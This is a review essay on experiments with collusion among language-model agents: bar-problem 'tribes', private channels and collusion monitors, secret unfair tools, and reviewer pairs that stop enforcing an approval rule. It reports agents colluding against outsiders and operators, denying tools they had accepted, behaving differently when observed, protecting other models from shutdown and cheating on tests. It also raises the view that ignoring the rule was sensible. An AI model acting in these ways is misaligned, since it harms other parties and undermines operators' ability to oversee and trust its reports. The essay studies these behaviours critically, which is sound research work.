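A group may fail to form because its members cannot agree on how to divide the gains. In *Shapley-Coop*, Hua, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed a procedure to help language models reach agreement. In their simplest example, one agent pays 1 to pull a lever, which lets the other collect 10. Together they gain 9, and neither can gain anything alone, so each has a Shapley value of 4.5. The agent that collects the 10 should therefore pay the other 5.5.

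In this procedure, agents first send messages announcing their plans. Each agent considers whether its plan would help or harm the others, then asks for payment or offers compensation. After the task, the agents estimate their contributions and negotiate a final division. Hua and colleagues report that the procedure improved cooperation and produced fair divisions in two games and a simulated software company.

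However, their formula for the final estimates does not give the Shapley value, because it uses only what the agent adds to the full group and averages that number with itself. In the lever example, each agent adds 9 to the full group, so each would claim 9 and the claims would total 18. In the glove market, both agents with a left glove would be entitled to nothing, because the group would earn just as much with only one of them, but their Shapley values are 1/6 each.

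Negotiation might still produce a reasonable division, and the software may not follow the formula exactly. More fundamentally, nobody observes what the group would have achieved without a given agent. The agents have to estimate it, and each gains if the others accept an exaggerated estimate of its contribution. The procedure also counts only contributions to the group, so a cartel that used it could divide its profits fairly while harming its customers.

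### Whether the "tribes" are coalitions

Two studies from 2026 report that AI agents form "tribes" when they compete for a limited resource. Both use a version of the El Farol Bar problem, named after a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't too crowded. In each round, every agent decides whether to request one unit from a supply with capacity C. If at most C agents request a unit, those agents score +1 and the others score −1. If more than C do, the supply overloads and the scores are reversed.

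In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four language models play a game for 30 to 100 rounds. They see recent demand but cannot send messages, and nobody tells them that the other players are also language models. The table shows how often the supply overloaded with four agents and a capacity of two. The second row is calculated from the payoffs, and the others are reported figures.

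| Agents | Rounds with overload |
|---|---|
| Random requests, half the time | 31% |
| Symmetric Nash equilibrium | 57% |
| Smaller models | 54% |
| Larger models | 73% |

Mori and Johnson find that all the models do worse than the random policy in the first row. But they instructed each agent to maximise its own payoff, which the random policy does not do. An agent should make a request if at most one other agent will, and hold back if all three others will. If all four agents use the same strategy, these two possibilities balance when each makes a request about 65% of the time, which overloads the supply in 57% of rounds. The smaller models therefore did about as badly as self-interested players should, and only the larger ones did clearly worse.

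Model size may not be the reason, because the runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities that the prompts gave the agents. In the runs with three agents and a capacity of one, all of which used larger models, overload ranged from 25% when every agent had a cautious personality to 89% when every agent had an optimistic one.

To identify tribes, Mori and Johnson pooled 154 agents from 43 runs and measured features such as how often each made requests and how long it went without success. They then grouped the agents using k-means clustering, in which the researcher chooses the number of clusters. They chose three and called them Aggressive, Conservative and Opportunistic. Because the agents came from different runs, two members of the same tribe may never have played together. The prompts also account for much of the sorting, since 58% of agents prompted to be cautious ended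 up in the Conservative cluster and 73% of those prompted to be optimistic ended up in the Opportunistic one.

The reported figures are also hard to reconcile. In one set of four-agent runs with larger models, 19 of the 20 agents fell into the Aggressive cluster. The cluster's 42 members made requests during an overload in 20.6% of rounds on average. If those runs had the 73% overload rate in the table, at least three of the four agents must have made requests in each overloaded round. The cluster's average would then be about 23.5%, even if the other 23 members never contributed to an overload.

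Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studies groups within a single run. Seven small language models each forecast the next level of demand, and a separate program turns each forecast into a probability of making a request. Some agents tend to follow their forecast and others tend to do the opposite. The program also assigns agents to tribes, tracks each agent's loyalty to its tribe and, when loyalty falls too low, moves the agent to the tribe with the most similar disposition. The agents usually end up in two opposing tribes of three, with one agent alone.

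At a capacity of two, adding tribes reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points. Johnson explains that agents in a tribe tend to act together, and that splitting the population into small tribes prevents all seven from making requests at once. When capacity was large, tribes made overload slightly worse. The change from reducing overload to increasing it came when capacity was about half the number of agents.

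The same point separated the cases where more sophisticated agents helped from those where they hurt. The simplest population overloaded a scarce supply least, while populations of diverse models that learned from experience did worse, though these diverse learners did best when supply was plentiful. But agents in the simplest population made requests at random with probability C/N, where N is the number of agents, so the designer had already matched their demand to the supply. The learning agents knew neither number. The comparison therefore does not show that a simple agent would do better than a learning agent with the same information.

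Johnson also reports that some tribe members profited while the system failed. At a capacity of one, agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2% of the time, although the supply was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. The winners in an overloaded round are the agents that held back, so at least 76 of those 84 percentage points must have come from rounds in which the winner received nothing from the supply. The scoring rule counts these as wins, but they don't show a tribe seizing a scarce resource.

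Neither kind of tribe is a coalition, because the agents do not coordinate for a joint advantage. In the first study, a tribe is a label for similar behaviour across separate runs. In the second, the tribe affects behaviour, but the program creates it, and Johnson leaves open whether agents would form such groups themselves. If four agents shared a supply with a capacity of two, a coalition of all four might take turns in pairs. The supply would never overload, and each agent's average score would rise from about −0.44 in the symmetric equilibrium to 0. Two of the agents might instead form a harmful side group and claim both units in every round. Giving the agents a way to communicate would show whether they form either arrangement.

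Agents can also follow the majority when they have no gain to share, a behavior that De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia study in a 2026 article in Science Advances. One way to distinguish this from a coalition is to change the payoffs. Agents that coordinate for gain should stop when coordination no longer benefits them, while agents that merely conform should continue. In the bar problem, conformity harms all the agents, because they overload the supply when they all make requests together.

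### Stakes, principals and histories

The language models in these experiments play for points that have no value outside the game. Telling a model to maximise its score can make it behave as if it cared about the result, but nobody risks a real loss. A firm whose agent conceded too much would lose money and could change the agent's instructions or replace it. Those changes might make agents more aggressive over time, but experiments with fixed models and prompts don't include them.

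Most of the designs also treat the agent and its principal as one player. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* comes closer to separating them by considering how a principal might choose an agent that bargains more patiently than the principal's own cost of delay would suggest. To detect an agent that serves its partners instead of its principal, researchers would need to score the principal's result separately from the agent's success at forming a group. They could then see whether an agent leaves a coalition that has stopped serving its principal.

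Agents that work together for months could learn whom to trust and develop conventions that cannot form in a short game. But principals would also replace some agents over that time, and the results of *CoopEval* suggest that this could break up both useful and harmful groups. Enforcement might also be less reliable than in the contract experiments, where a program carries out the agreed transfers at no cost. Two firms' agents, for example, could not count on a court to enforce a price-fixing agreement.

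## Experiments that give some agents a private channel

Two research teams have tested what language models do when they can coordinate in secret, rather than in the open as in the previous section's experiments. Nakamura and colleagues gave a private channel to two members of a cooperative team and measured whether their behaviour changed. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered players in competitive games a secret advantage and recorded whether they took it.

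### A team task with a known objective

Colosseum, the framework that Nakamura and colleagues built, gives a team a distributed constraint optimisation problem. Each agent controls some of the choices, and each scoring rule depends on some of those choices. The agents' shared objective is the total

F(x) = Σ_k f_k(x_{S_k}),

where x lists every choice and the scoring rule f_k depends only on the choices in the set S_k.

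In one task, each agent acts for a software engineer and either claims one ticket (a small piece of work) or skips. The team earns points for every ticket claimed, with more for urgent ones. It loses points for the effort each ticket requires of the engineer who claims it, and for any ticket that two agents claim. Each agent knows only its own engineer's skills and free hours, so the agents exchange messages before they choose. The other two tasks are scheduling meetings and moving patients and supplies through hospitals.

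Because the scoring rules are explicit, researchers can change one agent's choice and recompute the score without running the models again. The design leaves out memory and delayed effects, so it cannot show whether a coalition would last.

### Measuring actions and messages separately

Overall regret is the team's shortfall from a reference score. If the team earns 36 in normal operation and 33 after two agents get a private channel, its regret is 3.

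To see who gains, Nakamura and colleagues also calculate a regret for each agent. If r_i is the reward credited to agent i, x_i its own choice and x_−i everyone else's choices, then

regret of i = max over x_i′ of r_i(x_i′, x_−i) − r_i(x_i, x_−i).

An agent that earned 6 but could have earned 8 by claiming a different ticket has a regret of 2. Coalition advantage is the outsiders' average regret minus the coalition members' average regret. If the two members average 1 and the outsiders average 3, the coalition advantage is 2.

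Coalition advantage can be positive even when no one is harmed. Suppose every agent starts with a regret of 3, and the pair uses its channel to pick better tickets that nobody else wanted. The pair's regret might fall to 1 while the outsiders' stays at 3, which gives the same advantage of 2.

The measure can also miss a successful cartel. In the bidding game from the opening section, two agents that keep their bids low receive 3 each, but either could get 5 by outbidding the other, so each has a regret of 2. If they compete, they receive only 1 each but have no regret, so the cartel does worse by this measure. The problem is probably smaller in the ticket task, where partners have less reason to betray each other.

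For the messages, GPT-5.4 acts as a judge. It rates the conversation from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 5 under three sets of instructions, and Nakamura and colleagues average the results. On 36 transcripts, the judge agreed with the consensus of human raters about as well as an individual rater did. Together, the two measures distinguish three kinds of collusion:

| | Messages look collusive | Messages look normal |
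|---|---|---|
| Actions favour the coalition | Direct collusion | Hidden collusion |
| Actions do not favour the coalition | Attempted collusion | No collusion |

### What 19 models did with the channel

In the main test, Nakamura and colleagues chose two agents at random and gave them a private channel, which they described in the same neutral terms as the public one. The rest of the prompt stayed the same. In another condition, they also told the pair that it belonged to a secret coalition and should maximise the coalition's combined reward. They compared both conditions with teams that had only the public channel.

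| Change from the team without a private channel | Channel only | Channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Judge score rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

The gains in 11 of the 19 models in the first row are weak evidence of collusion. If the channel had no effect, random variation would still produce a gain in about half of the models. It would produce gains in 11 or more of the 19 about 32% of the time, but in 15 or more only about 1% of the time. The instruction therefore seems to have changed what agents did, but the channel alone may not have.

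Nakamura and colleagues test this directly in an appendix, comparing the two conditions on the same ten random versions of the task for each model. With the channel alone, coalition advantage rose by 0.31 on average (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19, one-sided p = 0.25), which could easily be due to chance. The judge score rose by 0.51 points (interval 0.35 to 0.71), which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

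These tests also change which kind of collusion the experiment seems to show. The main text describes the unprompted cases as more often hidden, because more models gained coalition advantage than gained a full point from the judge. But that comparison counts even the smallest gain in advantage and ignores judge gains below a full point. The appendix concludes that these cases are mainly attempted collusion, which fits the averages better.

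Even calling the agents' behavior attempted collusion may be too strong. In a message that Nakamura and colleagues print as an example of unprompted collusion, one agent says which task it will take and why it is suited to that task, suggests what its partner might do, and proposes avoiding duplicates. A good teammate might write the same thing on the public channel. The lowest scores on the judge's scale include "mild coordination that could be normal cooperation", so an average rise of half a point need not mean that the agents planned to harm anyone.

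One model, GPT-4.1-mini, did change its actions. Nakamura and colleagues ran it on 50 versions of the task and found that the channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). They had picked this model because its gain was large in the first ten versions, and they call the result exploratory. If the 50 versions include those ten, the estimate is probably too high. A test on 50 new versions would be fairer.

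They also acknowledge that the experiment does not separate secrecy from extra communication. A pair with a private channel can exchange more messages than the other agents, and might choose better tickets for that reason alone. To test this, researchers could give another pair an extra channel of the same capacity that every agent can read. If that pair gained as much, secrecy would not be the cause of the gain.

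Smaller models tended to gain more from the unprompted channel than larger ones, but this pattern may be noise because the channel had no reliable effect on average. When Nakamura and colleagues asked for collusion, harsher instructions were not more effective. In teams of Kimi K2 agents, a plain request to maximise the pair's reward produced more coalition advantage than prompts that urged deception. Attempts to persuade outsiders sometimes backfired. In the worst case, they multiplied the coalition's own regret by 2.77 because both members chose the same attractive task.

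### Coalitions that control a shared resource

In the hospital task, most agents run a department, and one distributes scarce supplies. Nakamura and colleagues compared coalitions that included the supplies agent with coalitions of departments from a single hospital. They gave each kind of coalition one of three secret goals. Overall regret here ranges from 0 to 1.

| Goal of the coalition | Overall regret with the supplies agent | Overall regret with departments only |
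|---|---|---|
| Favour its members without lowering the total | 0.04–0.09 | Close to normal |
| Favour its members, whatever happens to the total | 0.04–0.09 | 0.07–0.19 |
| Lower the total, even at its members' expense | 0.16–0.30 | 0.07–0.20 |

When the coalition with the supplies agent tried to favour its members, it usually gained an advantage over the outsiders while overall regret stayed normal. An operator who tracked only total performance would not have noticed. The same was true in the glove market, where two agents took a larger share of an unchanged total. Department coalitions had fewer useful actions. When they tried to favour themselves without lowering the total, their own regret was 0.20–0.32, compared with 0.02–0.08 for coalitions that included the supplies agent.

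Nakamura and colleagues conclude that operators should watch agents with such powerful roles more closely. That seems sensible, although these coalitions followed detailed instructions and each condition had only five random versions of the task. The results show what a coalition can do from a strong position, but give little evidence of how often an agent in that position would start one.

### Two countermeasures

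Nakamura and colleagues tested an automatic monitor on pairs of agents they had told to collude. The monitor, another copy of the agents' model, read the private channel and reported suspicious messages on the public one. Across 40 versions of the ticket task, the monitor cut coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. The confidence interval for the reduction runs from 0.71 to 6.06, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

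The monitor was told to flag any private agreement about who would take which task, whether or not it affected anyone else, so it would also flag two agents that were only trying to avoid duplicating work. The test does not show how much useful coordination this would discourage, because every pair was told to collude. The method also requires a channel that the operator can read.

The other countermeasure makes lies easier to check. In the meeting task, colluding agents repeatedly told the others that a colleague was unavailable. Without any safeguard, agents ended up believing the claim in 8 of 40 tests. When Nakamura and colleagues gave every agent a tamper-proof record of the colleague's real availability, this happened in none of the tests, even though the colluders kept repeating the claim. This works only for facts that the operator already has on record. Agents can also protect themselves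 to some extent by checking claims with their neighbours. In related tests where each colluder spread a different false claim, such checking often kept belief low in networks where agents were at most two links apart.

### Offering agents an unfair advantage

Zeng and Rudzicz put the choice to the agents directly. Their experiments use two games with four players:

- In Liar's Bar, a player lays cards face down and claims that they match a target card. The next player may challenge the claim. Whoever loses the challenge risks elimination, and the risk grows each time.
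- In Cleanup, players collect apples beside a river. Apples stop growing if the river becomes too polluted, but cleaning it earns nothing. A player can also "zap" a neighbour, which freezes it for five steps.

One player is offered either a private channel or a secret hint, which is strategic advice that only the alliance sees. If the player accepts, it names a partner, and the channel or hint becomes available only if the partner also agrees. Refusing carries no penalty.

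The standard offer explicitly describes the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. Ten of the twelve models still accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every offer. Claude's refusals blocked alliances that other models tried to form. GPT-4.1 accepted every hint but chose Claude as its partner 97% of the time, so only 3% of its offers led to a working alliance. A group's exposure to collusion can therefore depend on the combination of models in it, as well as on each model's willingness to collude.

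Zeng and Rudzicz then changed how the offer described the same tools. The table shows how many of the twelve models accepted more than half of their offers.

| Description in the offer | Private channel | Secret hint |
|---|---|---|
| Secret and unfair, from the game's designer | 10 | 10 |
| Private and exclusive, in neutral language | 12 | 11 |
| Secret and unfair, without naming the designer | 9 | 10 |
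| Secret, without the statement that it is unfair | 9 | 11 |
| Secret and unfair, with ethical concerns | 3 | 3 |
| Secret and unfair, with ethical concerns and possible penalties | 1 | 3 |

Claude refused every private channel at first, but accepted every one when the offer used neutral language. It still refused when the offer left out only the designer's name or only the word "unfair". Zeng and Rudzicz conclude that refusal can depend on warning words rather than on what the tool does. This matters because someone supplying a harmful tool would have no reason to label it.

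They also offered neutrally worded tools that were available to every player, to check whether the two models accept any tool described in neutral language. Qwen2.5-72B refused these tools and Claude accepted at most 37%, so a general willingness to accept neutrally worded tools does not explain the change.

The same dependence on wording appears in four newer models. Each figure in the next table comes from 50 offers in Liar's Bar, where the prompt didn't mention observers.

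| Model | Unfair channel | Neutral channel | Unfair hint | Neutral hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Some of these answers changed when the prompt mentioned an outside evaluator. Claude Sonnet 5 then refused everything, even when told that the evaluator could not see its decision. Zeng and Rudzicz also asked the newer models to report whether they had accepted a tool. In 72 of 456 cases, a model denied accepting a tool that the records showed it had accepted. Nearly all these denials came when the observer could see only the model's own report. Claude Sonnet 5 also denied accepting some tools that were fair to everyone, so its denials do not always conceal collusion. Either way, an operator should check the system's records rather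 than ask the agent.

### Whether acceptance means willingness to collude

GPT-4.1 called the advantage unfair in 90% of a sample of 40 explanations for accepting it. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 accepted partly because they had been instructed to win. When Zeng and Rudzicz stopped telling agents to maximise their survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hint fell from 100% to 14%, although it still accepted every private channel. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell to 24% for the hint and 68% for the channel, while acceptance by the eight open-weight models did not change.

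Accepting the tool may not be collusion, because the game's designer offers it. A player that accepts breaks no rule and does not defy the designer's intent. Zeng and Rudzicz reply that the outsiders never agreed to the tool and cannot detect it, and that most models still accept when the offer does not mention the designer. But that offer does not forbid the tool either. Only the last framing mentions possible penalties, such as disqualification, and under it seven of the eight larger models refused every offer. The experiment therefore shows that many models will take an unfair advantage that nobody has prohibited, but it is weaker evidence that they would break a clear rule to get one.

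Repeated ethical objections had less effect on whether models accepted the private channel than the wording of a single offer. Zeng and Rudzicz offered the channel ten times in one conversation, each time with a stronger ethical argument against using it. GPT-4.1's acceptance rate fell to 40%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 accepted every time.

### How the alliances affected other players

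Zeng and Rudzicz ran full games only with four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The larger models chose whether to accept a tool but never played with it. The table shows average scores per game before and after the tools became active, over three runs of each condition.

| Game and tool | Members before | Members after | Outsiders before | Outsiders after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bar, channel | 10.33 | 31.80 | 2.99 | 3.06 |
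| Liar's Bar, hint | 11.88 | 21.89 | 2.36 | 3.08 |
| Cleanup, channel | 6.79 | 5.87 | 5.54 | 0.32 |
| Cleanup, hint | 6.35 | 6.61 | 6.19 | 0.06 |

The same pairs' scores changed by at most about half a point in games without tools. Rewards became less equal with both tools in both games. In Liar's Bar, the members gained and the outsiders' scores stayed about the same. In Cleanup, the outsiders lost nearly all their rewards while the members gained little or nothing, and the total reward for all four players fell by about half.

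Zeng and Rudzicz argue that both games meet the formula of Foxabbott and colleagues, which requires every colluder to gain and every victim to lose. For Liar's Bar, they compare the outsiders' 3.06 points with 3.89 in games without tools. But the outsiders in these runs averaged only 2.99 before the channel existed, so the channel cannot have caused the gap. In Cleanup, the pair averaged 5.87 after getting a channel, and the same pair averaged 5.96 without one. The hint in Cleanup comes closest to meeting the formula, since its users averaged 6.61 compared with 5.62 without it, but half of that lead existed before they received the hint.

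Some of the members' gain in Liar's Bar may also come from better play. The two members challenged 98% of the claims they could before they had the channel, and 31% with it. The rules give 2 points for challenging a bluff, take away 1 for challenging an honest play, and give 2 for leaving an honest play alone. If the previous player bluffs with probability b, a challenge earns 3b − 1 on average and leaving the play alone earns 2 − 2b. Ignoring the risk of elimination, leaving it alone is better whenever b is below 60%. The members bluffed only 44–51% of the time, so they should often have left each other's plays alone even without an alliance. Telling the same players to challenge less, without giving them a channel, would show how much of the gain came from coordination.

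The agents' messages leave little doubt that they coordinated. Zeng and Rudzicz searched 1,869 messages from 31 games of Liar's Bar for typical phrases. About 80% of the messages revealed the sender's cards, 74% promised not to challenge the partner, and 74% named an opponent to target. The figures are rough because some phrases might simply repeat the tool's description. They also come from only one pair of models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B.

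In Cleanup, it is less clear why the outsiders collapsed. The members zapped in 65% of their actions both with and without the channel. They may have stopped zapping each other, so that every zap hit an outsider and kept it frozen. Counting who zapped whom would test this.

### A drift in behaviour and a declared choice

Nakamura and colleagues look for a drift in behaviour after the channel opens, without asking agents whether they want to collude. A drift could reveal collusion that no agent would admit to, but it could also come from harmless coordination. Zeng and Rudzicz record a declared choice, which is easier to interpret, but an agent that accepts an offered tool might never have looked for one, and might not use it well.

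The two kinds of test can give opposite results for the same model. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every openly unfair offer, but its judge score did not rise when it received an unprompted channel in a cooperative team. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every such offer, but its judge score rose when it received the channel. The tasks differ too much to say which result better predicts how either model would behave at work, but an operator who runs only one kind of test could reach the wrong conclusion about a model.

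Both designs also make coalitions easier to form, by assigning partners or inviting an agent to choose one. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) finds that some models can identify a willing partner on a channel that everyone reads, without being told how. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a team led by Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song found that models sometimes protected other models from shutdown without any instruction in the prompt to do so.

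A stronger experiment would combine the two designs. Researchers could give a team a cooperative task, forbid private agreements, and then offer two agents a neutrally described channel. They could compare pairs that accepted with pairs given an equally large public channel. This would show whether agents break a clear rule and whether doing so harms the rest of the team.

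## Experiments on how collusion starts and lasts in repeated work

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, tested whether agents start breaking a rule together when nobody invites them to. They had two agents check each other's work over ten episodes, under a rule about what evidence an approval needs, and recorded when both stopped following it. Two later studies used the same task. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, traced how the rule-breaking begins, and Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested what ends it.

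### A rule that only allows rejection

In each episode, each agent solves a separate task, such as testing a short Python program for bugs or searching a database, while the software logs its tool calls. The two agents then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. An agent may accept only if it has received its partner's complete log. But each agent can send only five messages of at most 200 characters, and a log is typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long. The complete log therefore never arrives, and the agents can follow the rule only by rejecting.

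The reward favours accepting the partner's work whenever that work is more likely than not to be correct. Both agents receive 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was in fact correct, regardless of the evidence behind it. If the partner's work is correct with probability p, accepting it earns 10p points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p). In the model that Luo and colleagues studied, p was about 0.87, so accepting earned about 8.7 points on average and rejecting about 1.3. After each episode, the agents learn whether their verdicts were right, and each writes a private note that stays in its memory.

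Rule-breaking is easier to sustain in this setup than in a cartel, which needs the threat of future punishment. Each agent gains by accepting even if its partner rejects. Both receive the same score, so they have nothing to divide and no reason to cheat each other. Their rule-breaking harms the operator, who wanted the work checked.

### Ten models

Luo and colleagues report that both agents accepted without the log at least once in 93.6% of sequences across ten models. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reports that they did so in 66% of all episodes, and that joint acceptance became the settled pattern in 79% of sequences. The next table gives Luo and colleagues' results by model for ten of the fifty task sequences, calculated from the published records. A sequence counts as settled if joint acceptance began by the sixth episode and was missing from at most one later episode.

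| Model | Episodes with joint acceptance | Sequences that settled into it | Own tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85% | 100% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 100% | 88.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 90% | 91.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 100% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72% | 90% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68% | 90% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56% | 60% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 60% | 84.0% |
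| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 70% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 10% | 86.0% |

With only ten sequences per model, small differences between models mean little. The reward doesn't explain the large differences, because at these success rates accepting was worth between 8.2 and 9.2 points to every model, yet Gemma rarely accepted and Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always did.

### Three routes to joint acceptance

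Rzeczpospolita describes three ways pairs came to ignore the rule, and names the model that most often took each. In 90% of its runs, Gemini 3.7 Flash negotiated openly, and the agents agreed to both accept because the log could not fit. GPT-5.6 Luna more often followed a partner's lead (62.5%). One agent accepted, the pair earned points for it, and the other then lowered its standards too. With Claude Opus 4.6, both agents usually decided separately to ignore the rule (68%).

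Only the explicit agreements clearly involve a coalition. Two agents that each break a rule for their own gain are not coordinating, even if they do it in the same episode. They may be copies of one model responding the same way to the same feedback. Cahyono applied the original study's test for explicit agreements to three other pairings and found them in 5 of 15 histories with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 4 of 15 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and none of 15 with GPT-6-Luna.

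The partner's example may also matter less than it seems. Luo and colleagues paired an ordinary Qwen3.6 agent with one they had trained to obey the rule. The ordinary agent still accepted without the log in 69.0% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% when paired with another ordinary agent. For this model at least, the feedback was enough to lead an agent to break the rule, even with a partner trained to obey it.

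That feedback changes agents' behavior gradually. In the first episode, every Qwen3.6 agent rejected its partner's work when the log was missing, and usually then learned that the work had been correct. After one such correction, 30% of agents accepted without the log at the next verdict. Of those still rejecting after three corrections, 83% accepted at the next verdict. Once an agent had accepted and earned points for it, it accepted again in the next episode 98% of the time.

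In the published records, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a private note relaxing the rule before they first accepted without the log. An agent that had rejected accepted the next time in 63.8% of cases after such a note and in 11.4% after any other note. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2% and zero. The notes may lead agents to accept, or agents may only be recording a decision they would have made anyway.

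### Paying for approval itself

Shi, Zhang and Yang also changed the reward so that agents earned points for accepting work whether or not it was correct. According to Rzeczpospolita, joint acceptance by Gemini 3.7 Flash then fell from 72% to zero, although an agent that only maximized points would have accepted every time. The newspaper's explanation is that the model broke the rule only when it could justify doing so as a way to judge the work accurately.

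That fits the notes, in which agents argue that a correct verdict matters more than the missing log. Alternatively, the model may have seen payment for approval as a bribe and refused for the same reason that models in Zeng and Rudzicz's experiment refused tools described as unethical. Either way, the size of the reward alone does not explain the behaviour, but the result covers only one model.

### After the reward stops

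Cahyono had pairs of agents play for reward until both had accepted without the log in two episodes, then saved each pair's history and resumed it under different conditions. All tasks were code checks with two rounds of messages. There were 15 histories per model. The table shows how often both agents accepted in the next four or five episodes.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
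|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and all memory is wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The second row is weak evidence of persistence, because the prompt still told the agents to maximise their reward and nobody had told them that the reward had ended. The third row is stronger evidence, because every episode opened with a notice that rewards were no longer paid. When the instruction to maximise reward was also deleted, GPT-6-Luna was still at 59%. One DeepSeek agent wrote: "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept." It seems to have come to regard accepting as the protocol.

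The penalty was too small to show much about incentives. Accepting without the log now earned 10p − 10 points, and rejecting still earned 10(1 − p). If p was again about 0.87, accepting earned −1.3 points and rejecting earned 1.3. An agent that kept accepting without the log therefore scored only 2.6 points less per verdict than one that rejected, and it had four episodes to notice this. The audit message, which named the broken rule, changed GPT-6-Luna's behavior much more than the points did.

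Persistence also depended on the task. In a pilot on database searches with five GPT-6-Luna histories, joint acceptance continued in 12 of 25 episodes after a silent stop, but in 1 of 25 when the agents were told of the stop. All these rates may be somewhat high, because Cahyono saved only pairs that had started breaking the rule within ten episodes.

### Replacing one partner

Cahyono replaced an agent by wiping its memory and leaving its partner's intact. "Returns" in the table means both agents accepted in two of the next five episodes.

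| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining agent accepts, reward stopped | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| Newcomer accepts, reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Joint acceptance returns, reward continuing | 15 of 30 runs | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Same, with both agents new | 2 of 15 runs | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

Without the reward, the remaining agent kept accepting beside a partner that always refused. Telling GPT-6-Luna that its partner was new made no difference. With the reward, joint acceptance returned. It returned sooner than it developed between two new agents, except with DeepSeek, where new pairs already reached it as fast as the test could measure. When the newcomer was a different model, joint acceptance returned in 69 of 90 runs, while mixed pairs in which both agents were new reached it in 38 of 90.

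Most of this difference may arise because only the newcomer has to learn to accept when its partner already does, while both agents must learn in an all-new pair. The newcomer's own acceptance rate is therefore the better measure of recruitment. For GPT-6-Luna, that rate was 40% with an experienced partner, compared with 31% among agents in all-new pairs. For DeepSeek, it was 79% in both cases. Only Gemini newcomers clearly accepted more often with an experienced partner, at 49% compared with 22%.

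### What the agents' memory carries

These pairs kept colluding after the payoff ended, even though accepting and rejecting then paid the same and the rule should have led them to reject. Pairs that had never received a reward followed the rule, and in 450 episodes the two agents never both accepted. Something in the other pairs' records outweighed the rule, which is why wiping both agents' memories stopped the collusion every time.

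Deleting part of the record worked less reliably. Deleting the past chat ended joint acceptance in GPT-6-Luna and cut it to 45% in Gemini, but left it at 100% in DeepSeek. Deleting the reasons agents gave for their verdicts cut joint acceptance to 26% in GPT-6-Luna and hardly affected the other two models. Deleting the private notes had little effect on any of the three (66%, 100% and 90%), so even if the notes help to start the rule-breaking, it can continue without them.

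One explanation is that agents repeat their last few verdicts out of habit. Cahyono tested this by taking histories from before the first joint acceptance, which were mostly rejections, and changing the rule to allow acceptance based on a summary. The agents switched at once, accepting in 88 of 90 first verdicts. But the test favored switching, because the new rule permitted acceptance and the agents had already received many messages that rejecting was wrong. A fairer test would start with agents that had long accepted under a lenient rule and then impose a strict one.

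Precedent fits better, because the record contains cases in which accepting a summary turned out to be right, and the agent uses them to decide what counts as enough evidence. In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories, agents that remembered only their last two episodes stopped colluding immediately, and agents that remembered five stopped as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. Cahyono concludes that unrewarded collusion does not sustain itself. The pilot doesn't quite establish that, because the pairs had already stopped colluding by the time they remembered only unrewarded episodes.

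Cahyono also calls the behaviour a convention, which seems less apt. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) defines a social norm as a shared way of acting backed by beliefs about what others do and what one ought to do. An agent that keeps accepting while its partner always refuses is not relying on what others do.

People can also keep colluding after losing what first supported their collusion, but replacing their partners does more to stop them than it does with AI agents. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, found that students playing rival firms kept prices high after losing the ability to talk. Chowdhury and Crede (2020), in *Post-Cartel Tacit Collusion*, attributed this persistence partly to prices staying where they were and partly to what players had learned about each other, and found that regrouping players with strangers prevented it. The games' payoffs may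 explain the difference. A reviewer loses nothing by accepting when another rejects, whereas a firm that keeps its price high makes no sales if a stranger undercuts it.

### Whether an impossible rule invites a workaround

One view is that the agents adapted sensibly to bad instructions, and that "collusion" is the wrong word. A manager who demanded a document that no one could send would expect staff to find another way. A reviewer that rejects everything turns away correct work 87% of the time, and the agents had no way to tell the operator that the rule could not work. Single agents respond similarly to impossible demands. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and frontier models frequently cheated.

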